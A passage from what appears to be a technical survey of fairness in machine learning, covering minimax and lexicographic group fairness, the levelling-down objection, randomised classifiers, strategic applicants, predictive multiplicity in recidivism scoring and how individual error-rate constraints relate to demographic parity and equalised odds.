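Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are classified in many tasks. The best available classifiers are wrong about Ana and Ben on 10% of tasks and about Cleo on 40%. No classifier in the hypothesis class can do better for Cleo, perhaps because her true labels depend on unrecorded information.

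| Constraint | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Exact equality | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Within 0.1 of a common rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Ceiling of 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ceiling of 0.3 | no solution | no solution | no solution | no solution |

Exact equality doubles the overall error without lowering Cleo's error rate. One way to reach it is to toss a coin for three quarters of the decisions about Ana and Ben, which raises each of their error rates from 0.1 to $0.25\times0.1+0.75\times0.5=0.4$.

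The result is different when lowering one person's rate raises another's. In the earlier example of A, B and C, one classifier was wrong only about C and the other only about A and B. The lowest ceiling that any mixture of the two can meet is 0.5, which requires the same even mixture as exact equality. So a ceiling allows a lower overall error than equality only if some people's rates can stay low without keeping the worst rate high.

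Equality requirements can also conflict with each other. Suppose a bank equalises both false positive and true positive rates between two groups, in which shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the applicants would repay. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \min(p,1-p)\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{|p_a-p_b|}\right),$$

where $p$ is the overall share who would repay and $\Delta$ is the gap in acceptance rates. If the groups are equally large, 50% and 20% would repay, and the bank must also keep the acceptance gap to 5 percentage points, its error is at least 29%. Rejecting everyone gives 35%. A bank can combine any number of ceilings on error rates without ruling out the perfect classifier.

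### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for a change that makes people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. The objection is that such a change is not an improvement in any way. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, apply this objection to systems that predict which children are at risk of abuse at home. Most of the families involved may be disadvantaged, so raising the error for the groups that are easier to predict can't count as redistribution from rich to poor. Some critics of equal rates would instead require a minimum standard for every group, such as a true positive rate of at least 90%, which is equivalent to a ceiling of 10% on the false negative rate.

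Leben's *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* treats the spread of errors over groups as a distribution problem whose solution depends on the moral principle one starts from. Egalitarians have several replies to the levelling-down objection, including two that do not require misclassifying Ana and Ben more often. A modest one is that levelling down is better in one respect, because it increases equality, but can still be worse overall. Another is that equality has value only under certain conditions, such as when somebody benefits from it.

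O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that how far egalitarian principles reach depends on the different ways inequality can be bad. These may include harms that error rates don't measure. If a public system keeps misjudging one group, other people may come to see the group's members as second-class, and closing the gap might help those members even if their own error rate stays the same. This is a claim about how people react to the system, so it needs separate evidence.

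The case for equality is much stronger when the wrong is a burden that somebody has to carry. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Savulescu and Cameron supported locking down only the elderly, partly because a total lockdown would level down. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) defends egalitarianism against that argument. A total lockdown levels down only if the elderly gain nothing when others share the restrictions.

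When a fixed total burden is shared unequally, equalizing it lowers the highest rate. Suppose airport staff must carry out a total of six searches on three regular travellers over ten days. If one traveller gets all six, the daily search rates are 0.6, 0 and 0, whereas equal sharing gives each traveller a rate of 0.2. When the rates of $n$ people must sum to $S$, at least one person's rate must be $S/n$ or higher, and only equal rates keep everyone at or below $S/n$. The lowest possible ceiling is therefore the same constraint as exact equality. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) uses a similar fact for two groups competing for a scarce resource. Outside degenerate cases, under the policy that does best for the worse-off group, the share of members who both have a positive label and receive the resource is the same in each group.

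Classification errors don't usually have a fixed total, so whether equality levels down is an empirical question about the data and the hypothesis class.

### Bounded group loss

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, study a ceiling called bounded group loss:

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,f(X))\mid A=a\big]\le\zeta_a\quad\text{for every group }a.$$

Here $\ell$ can be the error of a yes-or-no decision or of a numerical prediction, such as a student's grades, and each group may have its own ceiling. The algorithm solves the familiar game with one dual weight $\lambda_a$ per group. If the data contain $n$ people, $n_a$ of them in group $a$, the learner multiplies the loss of each person in group $a$ by $1/n+\lambda_a/n_a$.

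This multiplier is always positive, whereas equal-rate constraints can produce negative ones. Diana and colleagues point out that this helps in practice, because an exact solution to a weighted least-squares regression is easy to find when all the weights are positive. Negative weights can remove the convexity that makes it easy.

Unlike demographic parity, bounded group loss may be impossible to satisfy, so the algorithm also has to detect when there is no solution. If a group's loss can't be brought below its ceiling, Agarwal and colleagues suggest collecting more data about the group's members or recording more informative features. Their experiments cover only demographic parity, so the evidence on ceilings comes from later work.

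### Lowering the ceiling as far as it will go

Minimax group fairness removes the need to choose $\zeta$ by looking for the lowest ceiling that some randomised classifier can meet:

$$\min_Q\ \max_a\ r_a(Q).$$

Diana and colleagues' algorithm starts by weighting each group by its share of the population. In each round, it finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, then multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is that group's error in the round and $\eta$ is a step size. It outputs an even mixture of all the classifiers found. With $K$ groups, the worst rate is within $\nu$ of the minimum after $\ln K/(2\nu^2)$ rounds, or about 460 rounds for ten groups and $\nu=0.05$. A second algorithm minimises overall error under a chosen ceiling, and its corresponding bound is about 18 million rounds.

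One experiment on COMPAS data protected race and sex at once and compared a minimax method with the 2018 reduction set to equalise error rates. The minimax classifier's training error ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5% across groups. The equal-error classifier's was 38% to 39% in every group, so even the worst-off group did worse under equal rates. In principle, one could equalise the minimax rates at about 32.5% by adding errors to the better-off groups. But the classifiers were mixtures of linear rules, which can't add errors to one group without affecting others, and the search was a heuristic.

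Minimizing the worst group's false positive rate alone is trivial, since a classifier that never predicts reoffending has no false positives. It is more useful to measure how much each ceiling on that rate reduces accuracy. The most accurate COMPAS model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. A ceiling of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and a ceiling of zero gave 44%.

In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) add the requirement that no other classifier be better for one group and at least as good for the rest, which they call "no unnecessary harm". They tested it by using notes from an intensive care unit to predict which patients would die. They defined eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, so each group contains only deaths or only survivals, and its accuracy is the share of these that the classifier predicted correctly.

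| | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Training with equal numbers from each group | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equality | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The minimax method greatly improved accuracy in the worst group but lowered average accuracy by 13 percentage points. The further adjustment towards equality levelled down accuracy, lowering the average by almost four more points without helping the worst group.

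On the Adult income data, Martinez and colleagues found that minimax training hardly changed the accuracy gap between men and women. With logistic regression, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.0% for men and fell from 92.3% to 91.9% for women. Closing the remaining gap by misclassifying more women would lower overall accuracy by about 3.5 points without improving accuracy for men.

They explain such gaps by splitting each group's risk into two parts. The first is the error that even the best possible classifier for that group alone would make, given the recorded features. The second is the error added by using the shared classifier instead. Minimax training can reduce only the second part.

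### When the lowest ceiling is a bad bargain

A ceiling can also make a classifier less accurate for the majority. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a linear classifier with two features, one equally useful for both groups and the other related to the label in opposite directions in each group. The classifier has the lowest worst-group error only if it ignores the second feature completely.

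With signal strengths of 1 for the shared feature and 2 for the conflicting one, the best classifier for the first group misclassifies 1.3% of that group and 91% of the second. The minimax classifier misclassifies 16% of each. If the second group is a tenth of the population, switching to the minimax classifier raises overall error from about 10% to 16%. Separate classifiers would give both groups an error of 1.3%, so most of the 16% comes from using one classifier for both groups.

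Minimax training may also have no effect on a flexible model. If the model labels every training example correctly, its training error is zero in every group, so it is already minimax optimal on those data. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, notes that minimax methods then produce the same solutions as ordinary training. The toolkit can instead maximise the lowest group accuracy directly.

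Some recent methods apply the idea to particular kinds of error. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) finds, in each batch of training images, the subgroup whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted risk and the subgroup whose healthy patients have the highest. It then penalises the model for ranking those sick patients below healthy ones, or those healthy patients above sick ones.

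### The second-worst rate, and the third

The lowest ceiling, set at 0.4 by Cleo's rate, still allows Ana and Ben any rates from 0.1 to 0.4. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) therefore minimises the highest rate, then the second-highest among the classifiers that achieve that minimum, and so on. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, this gives rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.

The difficulty is that a tiny error at the first step can change the later ones completely, as in this version of their example.

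| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Classifier 2 | 52% | 0% | 50% |
| Even mixture | 51% | 25% | 25% |

Only classifier 1 keeps the highest rate down to 50%, so it is the exact solution. If sampling error leads the algorithm to accept a highest rate of 51%, the even mixture becomes available, and its much lower second-highest rate makes it the preferred choice. Group 3's error then rises from zero to 25%. Diana and colleagues allow for this in their approximate definition, where they evaluate each step against the classifiers still available after the earlier, slightly loosened steps.

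The second-highest rate isn't linear in the mixture either. If one classifier has group errors of 1, 0 and 0 and another has 0, 1 and 0, the second-highest rate is 0 for each but 0.5 for an even mixture. The constraints can limit sums instead, so that the total error of any $k$ groups does not exceed the sum of the $k$ highest rates in the optimal solution. Twenty groups produce more than a million of these constraints, but the dual player can find the most violated one by sorting the groups by error and checking the worst $k$.

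### A ceiling for one person

On a single loan decision, the two applicants with identical files but different outcomes have error rates of $1-p(x)$ and $p(x)$, so at least one rate is 0.5 or higher. A ceiling of 0.5 on every individual rate requires a coin toss for these two but lets the bank classify everyone else as accurately as it can. Meritocratic fairness would require the same chance for everyone.

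That advantage disappears if such pairs occur for every set of features. Suppose 95 of every 100 applicants with any given set of features would repay. Accepting all 100 produces five mistakes, while keeping each person's error rate at or below 0.5 requires deciding each case by a coin toss, which produces 50 mistakes on average.

Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, prove a general result about protecting every possible group above a minimum size, including groups defined by their outcomes. For two labels, the critical size as a share of the population is

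$$\rho^*=2\,\mathbb E\big[\min\{\Pr(Y=1\mid X),\Pr(Y=0\mid X)\}\big].$$

If the minimum group size is $\rho^*$ or smaller, the minimax solution is to predict a probability of one half for everyone. The theorem covers cross-entropy and the Brier score, two standard losses for predicted probabilities. In the loan example, $\rho^*=2\times0.05=10\%$. Five defaulters and five repayers make up a tenth of the applicants, and if all applicants have the same chance of acceptance, these ten people have an average error of 50%, whatever that chance is. In any large population, a single person is far below $\rho^*$, so Martinez and colleagues conclude that a minimum group size is essential.

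Averaging over tasks makes individual ceilings workable for most people, but not for people like Cleo. If one person in 10,000 can't have an error rate below 0.4, no common ceiling can be lower than 0.4, and that ceiling would let everyone else's error rate rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The lender could exempt a small share of people, but Cleo would then have no protection. The lexicographic approach would keep lowering the other rates, but with 10,000 people, errors can build up over its 10,000 steps.

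A separate ceiling for each person, like the separate ceilings for groups in bounded group loss, would suit both Ana and Cleo if the lender knew the lowest rate achievable for each. Estimating those rates would take many labelled tasks per person, as auditing individual rates does.

A rate that seems irreducible may also reflect the data or the classifier more than the person. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that a learning algorithm can leave large disparities between subgroups even when a perfect classifier exists, because training samples are drawn at random. The lender would therefore need to try more data, better features and a more flexible hypothesis class before accepting 0.4 as the lowest rate achievable for Cleo.

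## What random decisions gain, and what they do to a person

Many of the fair classifiers described so far decide some cases by chance. This can improve accuracy under a fairness constraint, but some applicants will be denied a loan they would have received if the draw had gone the other way.

### When randomising improves accuracy

Without a fairness constraint, a bank that wants the fewest mistakes gains nothing from chance. It should simply accept everyone who is more likely than not to repay. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, show that demographic parity can change this. (This is Sushant Agarwal, not the Agarwal of the 2018 reduction.) Here is their example with eight applicants:

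| Group | File | Would repay | Would default | Best chance of acceptance under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | good | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | poor | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The four applicants in group 0 have identical files, so a fixed rule must accept all of them or none. To match that rate in group 1, it must do the same there, and either way it makes four mistakes. Tossing a coin for each member of group 0 lets the bank accept half of each group on average, with three expected mistakes. The best unconstrained rule makes two, so randomising reduces the expected number of extra mistakes due to parity from two to one.

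The general solution has the same form. The bank ranks each group's files by the share of people with that file who repay, then accepts the same top fraction of each group. It needs a coin for at most one file per group, the one that straddles the cutoff. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the error is a convex function of this fraction, made up of straight segments, so the bank can minimize it by checking only the fractions at which one file ends and the next begins. Requiring equal false positive rates, or equal true positive rates, leads to a similar rule, but the top fraction can differ between groups.

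Randomisation gains little when few people share a file. If no more than five people in a group of 10,000 have the same file, a fixed cutoff can get within 0.05 percentage points of any acceptance rate. The theorems assume that the bank knows the whole population's distribution and everyone's group, and can use any classifier. Randomisation can help more when the bank is restricted to a limited hypothesis class.

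Constraints on individuals depend much more on randomness. Under a fixed rule, everyone's chance of acceptance is 0 or 1, so metric fairness lets the bank treat two people differently only if they are the maximum distance apart.

### Applicants who respond to the cutoff

This problem gets worse when applicants can change their features. Zuo and Khalili study strategic classification, in which people do so when a better decision is worth the cost. Suppose a bank accepts scores of 650 and above, and raising a score by 50 points costs exactly as much as a loan is worth.

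| Original score | Score after responding | Cost to the applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599 | 599 | none | reject |
| 600 | 650 | the full value of the loan | accept |
| 650 | 650 | none | accept |

In this model, altering a score doesn't change the true label. The bank is in effect accepting everyone who started at 600 or above.

Zuo and Khalili apply metric fairness twice. Two people's expected decisions may differ by no more than a constant $M_p$ times the distance between their features, and their expected costs by no more than $M_c$ times that distance. A fixed threshold breaks both conditions, however large the constants, because people just above and just below 600 can be arbitrarily similar and still get different decisions at different costs. (The theorem excludes thresholds so low that everyone ends up accepted.)

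The solution is to draw the threshold $t$ at random from a distribution with density $p(t)$. If $C$ is the most an applicant will raise their score $s$, their chance of acceptance is the probability that $t\le s+C$. When the density never exceeds $L$, this chance rises by at most $L$ for each additional point of original score. For example, if thresholds are spread evenly from 600 to 700 and $C=50$, an applicant with an original score of 599 has a 49% chance of acceptance, and one with 600 has a 50% chance.

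To find the most accurate distribution, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of thresholds into bins of width $w$ and solve a linear program:

$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^K A_kp_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\sum_{k=1}^K p_k=1,\qquad 0\le p_k\le L.$$

Here $p_k$ is the density in bin $k$, and $A_k$ is the error rate integrated over that bin. Because the bins have equal widths, the solution fills those with the lowest error first, each up to the cap $L$, until the probabilities sum to 1. The thresholds therefore cover a total width of at least $1/L$, and a stricter limit on unfairness forces the bank to use thresholds with higher error. Demographic parity adds linear constraints and a separate distribution for each group.

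The experiments used data on 5,000 simulated credit applicants and 18,692 law students. The F1 score measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 by combining the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The last column gives the largest difference in acceptance chance per unit of distance between any two people in the data.

| | F1 score | Largest difference per unit of distance |
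|---|---|---|
| Credit, fixed threshold | 0.986 | 4.42 |
| Credit, $L=1$ | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Credit, $L=0.1$ | 0.975 | 0.10 |
| Law school, fixed threshold | 0.680 | 3.16 |
| Law school, $L=1$ | 0.587 | 0.56 |
| Law school, $L=0.3$ | 0.545 | 0.18 |

The credit results look excellent, but they hardly test strategic behaviour. With the costs in that experiment, applicants gain nothing by raising their scores by more than 0.1, while the thresholds at $L=0.1$ cover at least 10 points. In contrast, law students could profitably raise their standardised grade by a full standard deviation, and even the loosest limit lowered the F1 score by 0.09.

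The theory also averages over each applicant's best response to each possible threshold, which assumes that applicants learn which threshold the bank has drawn before they respond. People who know only the distribution might behave differently. Even so, *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that metric fairness gives a randomised classifier considerable protection against manipulation, since a small change in someone's features can raise their chance of acceptance only slightly.

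### One draw for everybody or a draw for each person

A bank can draw one classifier at random and use it for all applicants, or draw a new one for each. Suppose classifier 1 accepts Dana and rejects Eli, and classifier 2 does the reverse. The bank draws each with probability one half.

| Outcome | One draw for both | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 0% | 25% |
| Only Dana accepted | 50% | 25% |
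| Only Eli accepted | 50% | 25% |
| Neither accepted | 0% | 25% |

Dana and Eli each have a 50% chance in both columns, so no constraint on individual rates can distinguish the two methods. A bank with money for exactly one loan needs the single draw. If one classifier instead accepted both applicants and the other rejected both, a single draw would always give Dana and Eli the same result, but the column for separate draws would stay the same.

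The choice also affects group rates. With a single draw from the earlier mixture of two classifiers, the acceptance gap is either +0.30 or −0.10. With separate draws and 10,000 applicants in each group, the gap will almost always be within 0.02 of its average of 0.05.

With separate draws, the same person can get inconsistent decisions by applying again, a practical drawback that Agarwal and Deshpande mention. Someone with a 30% chance of acceptance who applies five times has an 83% chance of being accepted at least once. The bank can prevent this by recording the first draw and reusing it.

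### When a lottery is fair

An applicant with a 70% chance of approval who loses the draw gets no loan. The individual error rate of 0.3 describes the bank's procedure, but it does little to help a good borrower who needed the money and was rejected. This is a serious objection to treating equal chances as equal treatment.

The usual reply is that a lottery is fair when people have equal claims to something they can't share. If two pupils are equally suited to the last place at a school, a draw gives them the same chance, while any fixed rule has to favour one of them for an irrelevant reason, such as the order of their surnames.

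This reply applies to only some of the lotteries in fair classification. The four applicants in group 0 have equal claims as far as the bank can tell, but loans aren't scarce in that example. The bank would lend to all four without the parity constraint, so it is levelling down when it turns some away at random only to make the rates match.

Applicants can also have unequal claims. With thresholds spread between 600 and 700, applicants with original scores of 605 and 620 have chances of 55% and 70%. If the bank draws a separate threshold for each applicant, it has a 16.5% chance of accepting the one with 605 and rejecting the one with 620. A single threshold for everyone can't produce this reversal, so it is easier to defend to the applicant with the higher score.

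### Removing the randomness

One way to avoid a lottery is to train a classifier for each point in a grid of dual weights and keep the most accurate one that meets the constraint. This worked well in the 2018 experiments, but it can fail. In the same two-classifier example, neither classifier meets the tolerance on its own, so the search fails whichever grid is used.

Grid search is also impractical for individual constraints. Trying ten values for each of two dual weights means training 100 classifiers, but doing the same with one weight for each of 200 people would mean training $10^{200}$.

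Another approach keeps the randomised classifier's acceptance chances $p(x)$ but replaces each random draw with a fixed number. The bank could compute this number, between 0 and 1, from the applicant's record using a formula whose results look random, and accept the applicant if it is at most $p(x)$. In a large population this roughly preserves the group rates. But even trivially different records get unrelated numbers, so two nearly identical applicants with a chance of 0.5 get different decisions half the time. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* describes the same flaw in an earlier method, which preserved aggregate outputs but typically gave similar people very different predictions.

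The bank could instead choose one number $u$ at random and accept everyone whose chance is at least $u$. The probability that two people get different decisions is then $|p(x)-p(x')|$, so people with similar chances usually get the same decision. But if thousands of applicants have a chance of 0.5, the bank accepts all of them or none, which can badly distort the group rates. With either method, once the bank has fixed the random numbers, each person's error rate on that decision is 0 or 1 again.

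### Randomness that nobody chose

Even a fixed classifier may depend on chance. Many training programs start from a random seed, and changing the seed can produce an equally accurate model that decides some people's cases differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. In their 2025 review, Ganesh and colleagues use "randomness" only for arbitrariness that somebody controls on purpose. Such randomness can be useful, for example to keep the same people from being rejected by every employer.

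Uncontrolled arbitrariness creates practical problems for the people it affects. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) give the example of job applicants who can't predict which applications are worth the effort. If an applicant follows advice on improving their chances, the employer's next model update may make that advice useless.

A fairness constraint can increase multiplicity, even though it rules out some models. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a simple example. Without a constraint, one threshold is the most accurate. A limit on unequal error rates rules it out and leaves two thresholds, one on either side, that are equally accurate and equally fair. The decision for anyone who falls between them depends on which one the developer happens to pick.

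They also tested this on real data by training ten models with different random seeds and applying several fairness methods, including the 2018 reduction, to each. On Brazilian exam data, the average gap in true and false positive rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy dropped only from 67% to 66%. But with the reduction and one other method, scores varied much more between seeds for half the people and less for the other half. In one task predicting students' performance, the seed made little difference for about half the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin toss. The choice of method matters, since models from another fairness method agreed on 90% of cases.

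Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, studied which people get a different decision when a fairness method replaces an ordinary model. They compared methods that achieved similar accuracy and fairness on five data sets. In every case, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them.

Running the same method again could also change different people's decisions. On the Dutch census data, the least stable method changed 27% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.01% of decisions changed in every one of the ten runs. A deterministic method changed the same people's decisions every time, but on that data set it changed 48% of decisions.

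Disagreement between models can make individual error rates more equal. Long and colleagues prove that models with equal accuracy in every group can still disagree about everyone. For example, ten models could each be wrong about a different tenth of the population. If the developer picks one at random, everyone has an individual error rate of exactly 10%, which is perfect equality by that measure. If all ten models were wrong about the same people, there would be no multiplicity, but those people would have an error rate of 100%.

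### Self-consistency in recidivism scores

Self-consistency measures arbitrariness for one person. It is the probability that two models from separate training runs give that person the same label. If each run independently has a probability $q$ of misclassifying the person, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{self-consistency}=(1-q)^2+q^2.$$

This equals 1 if the models all get a person right or all get them wrong. It is lowest, at 0.5, when $q=0.5$.

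In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) adapted the measure to a fixed set of models. They studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built simple scoring models and searched for accurate ones with small gaps in error rates between groups. They tested the resulting 78 models on 1,881 people released in 2019.

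Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on agreement for any set of models with a given average error. For 78 models with an average error of 30%, the limit is about 57%, so these models agreed far more than the minimum. Their formulas were quite different, but they made many of the same mistakes, and most disagreements were about people near the cutoff.

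This is more encouraging than the 2023 results, although the settings are very different. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may be high partly because every model had to keep the error gaps small and follow sensible rules, such as never raising someone's risk score for progress in rehabilitation.

For the remaining disagreements, they propose giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models, following the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in favour of the defendant. The positive label here is a prediction that the person will return to prison.

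| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as currently used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| New scoring model without the search for smaller gaps | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The lowest-score policy was more accurate, averaged over the two true labels, than combining the models or choosing one at random. But adding models to the set can lower a person's lowest score and never raise it, so the number of models affects how lenient the policy is, and someone still has to decide how many false negatives are acceptable.

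### The same model on different hardware

Even a single trained model can give different decisions on different computers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and thresholds fixed and changed how the computer did the arithmetic. The tasks covered income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission.

A small language model made all 204,204 decisions the same way with strict 32-bit arithmetic as it did at higher precision. A faster setting that rounds some numbers changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the two sets only partly overlapped. These changes did not affect the result of a planned fairness test. An 8-bit version, which takes fewer resources to run, changed about 1.8% of decisions overall and 4.1% on the hospital data.

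In one case, the 8-bit version of a larger model passed an audit that the 32-bit version had failed. The gap between men's and women's rates of positive classification fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the tolerance of 5. But the 8-bit version also gave 54% of people the positive label instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the gap was 5.4 points. They conclude that ordinary changes in precision don't routinely reverse audit results. At the planned thresholds, pass-or-fail results changed only where sampling error had already left them uncertain.

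An auditor can therefore worry less about hardware than about sample size, as long as the audit uses the same configuration as the deployed system. But the choice of processor can change the outcome for a person near the threshold.

### Why ensembles are more consistent

An ensemble combines several models by averaging their scores or taking a vote. The accidents of individual training runs tend to cancel out, so two independently trained ensembles agree more often than two single models do. For someone whom each model has the same independent chance of misclassifying, a vote among 11 models has these effects:

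| Error rate of one model | Error rate of the vote | Self-consistency of one model | Self-consistency of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 8% | 58% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 92% | 58% | 86% |

Long and colleagues prove that the chance that two ensembles give a person very different average scores falls exponentially with the number of models. Their bound requires nearly 900 models to keep those scores within 0.1 of each other with 95% probability. In their experiments, combining only 30 fair models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on American high school data, reduced the variation to that of ordinary models without a fairness method. The ensembles also remained fair, although a vote among fair models can break the constraint that each of them satisfies.

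Voting can also undo a constraint on individual error rates. In the table, it turns error rates of 30% and 70% into 8% and 92%. In the earlier example of A, B and C, where the mixture used classifier 1 with probability 60%, a weighted majority vote would always follow classifier 1, so its decisions would be consistent but always wrong about C.

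## How individual constraints compare with demographic parity and equalised odds

The choice between these constraints depends partly on what data a lender has. Demographic parity needs only decisions and group membership, while average individual fairness needs true labels for the same people on many tasks. In the table, protected attributes are the characteristics that define the groups, such as race and sex.

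| Constraint | What the rate averages over | Data needed | Protected attributes | Promise to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | members of a group | decisions | needed | none beyond the group's average |
| Equalised odds | members of a group with the same true label | decisions and true labels | needed | none beyond the group's average |
| Subgroup fairness | members of each subgroup in a chosen family | decisions, and true labels for error rates | needed | none, although the averages cover smaller groups |
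| Average individual fairness | tasks and random draws | true labels for each person on many tasks | not needed | an error rate close to the common rate, except for an exempt share |
| Meritocratic fairness | random draws | true labels or a reliable estimate of merit | not needed | at least as good a chance as anyone of equal or lower merit |
| Metric fairness | random draws | a distance between any two people | needed only if the metric uses them | a chance close to that of similar people |
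| Approximate metric fairness | random pairs of people | a distance between any two people | needed only if the metric uses them | probably the same, but with no guarantee |

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the standard post-processing method for equalised odds assumes that everyone's recorded group is correct. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that most methods for combining group and individual fairness need complete data on protected attributes during training, which organisations rarely have.

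### What equal individual rates imply for groups

Average individual fairness doesn't mention groups, but it limits their error rates anyway. Suppose everyone's error rate $e(x)$, averaged over tasks, is within $\alpha$ of a common rate $\gamma$. The error rate of any group $G$ is the average of its members' rates, so

$$\gamma-\alpha\ \le\ \mathbb E[e(x)\mid x\in G]\ \le\ \gamma+\alpha.$$

Any two groups' rates therefore differ by at most $2\alpha$. This holds for every group, including those nobody thought to list before training.

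The same argument works for Kearns and colleagues' false positive version. If we pool a group's decisions over all tasks, its false positive rate is a weighted average of its members' rates, with more weight on people who are truly negative more often. Equalising individual false positive and false negative rates would therefore give equalised odds on the pooled decisions.

The exempt share $\beta$ weakens the guarantee for small groups. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the population, as many as $q=\min(1,\beta/s)$ of its members could be exempt, and the classifier could be wrong about them every time. The group's error rate could then reach $(1-q)(\gamma+\alpha)+q$. These are the results for $\gamma=0.2$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.01$:

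| Group's share of the population | Members who could be exempt | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 32.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1% or less | 100% | 100% |

### Parity over all tasks but not within any of them

Suppose two equally large groups face two equally common tasks, and everyone qualifies for a positive label on both. In task 1 the classifier rejects all of group 1 and accepts all of group 2, and in task 2 it does the reverse. Everyone's error rate is one half, so average individual fairness holds with $\alpha=\beta=0$. But within each task, the groups' acceptance rates and true positive rates differ by 100 percentage points. If task 1 decides who gets a mortgage and task 2 decides who gets a shop discount, the errors harm group 1 much more than group 2.

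A regulator could require demographic parity on mortgages in addition to the individual constraints. This adds linear constraints on the mortgage classifier, so the whole problem is still a linear program. It always has a solution if the lender can toss a coin for every decision, although requiring both kinds of fairness may reduce accuracy.

A classifier can also make different kinds of mistakes for people with equal error rates. In this example, each person faces ten tasks, and the classifier gets one of them wrong.

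| | Each member of group 0 | Each member of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a positive true label | 8 | 2 |
| Mistake | one false positive | one false negative |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 0% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 50% |

Individual error rates are exactly equal here, but neither demographic parity nor equalised odds holds, even over all ten tasks. Conversely, the classifier from the society of 400, when used on every task, can satisfy both group constraints and still be wrong every time about a black woman who always deserves acceptance.

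### When metric fairness brings parity

Metric fairness leads to demographic parity if the groups are similar enough under the metric. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the Earthmover distance. Imagine pairing each member of group $S$ with a member of group $T$, choosing the pairs so that the average distance within them is as small as possible. (If the groups differ in size, people can be split between several partners.) That smallest average is the Earthmover distance $d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T)$. Two people in a pair can differ in their chances by at most their distance, so the groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most the average distance. Dwork and colleagues prove that this limit is exact when no distance exceeds 1:

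$$\max_{p\text{ metric-fair}}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim S}[p(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim T}[p(x)]\Big)=d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T).$$

For example, suppose the distance between two people is the difference in their scores. Group $S$ has scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and group $T$ has scores of 0.3 and 0.7. The pairing with the smallest average distance matches 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.4 with 0.7, for an average of 0.2. No metric-fair classifier can therefore have an acceptance gap above 20 percentage points. The metric-fair classifier that accepts each person with a probability equal to their score has exactly that gap.

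When the groups are far apart, the two constraints can leave a lender with no useful choice. Dwork and colleagues describe two loan adverts, one with better terms. In a version with 1,000 people, group $S$ has 90 members with low credit scores and 10 with high scores, while group $T$ has 90 with low scores and 810 with high scores. People with similar scores are at distance 0, and the two score levels are at distance 1. Showing the better advert to everyone with a high score is metric-fair, but it reaches 90% of $T$ and only 10% of $S$. If low scorers see it with probability $a$ and high scorers with probability $b$, parity requires

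$$0.9a+0.1b=0.1a+0.9b,$$

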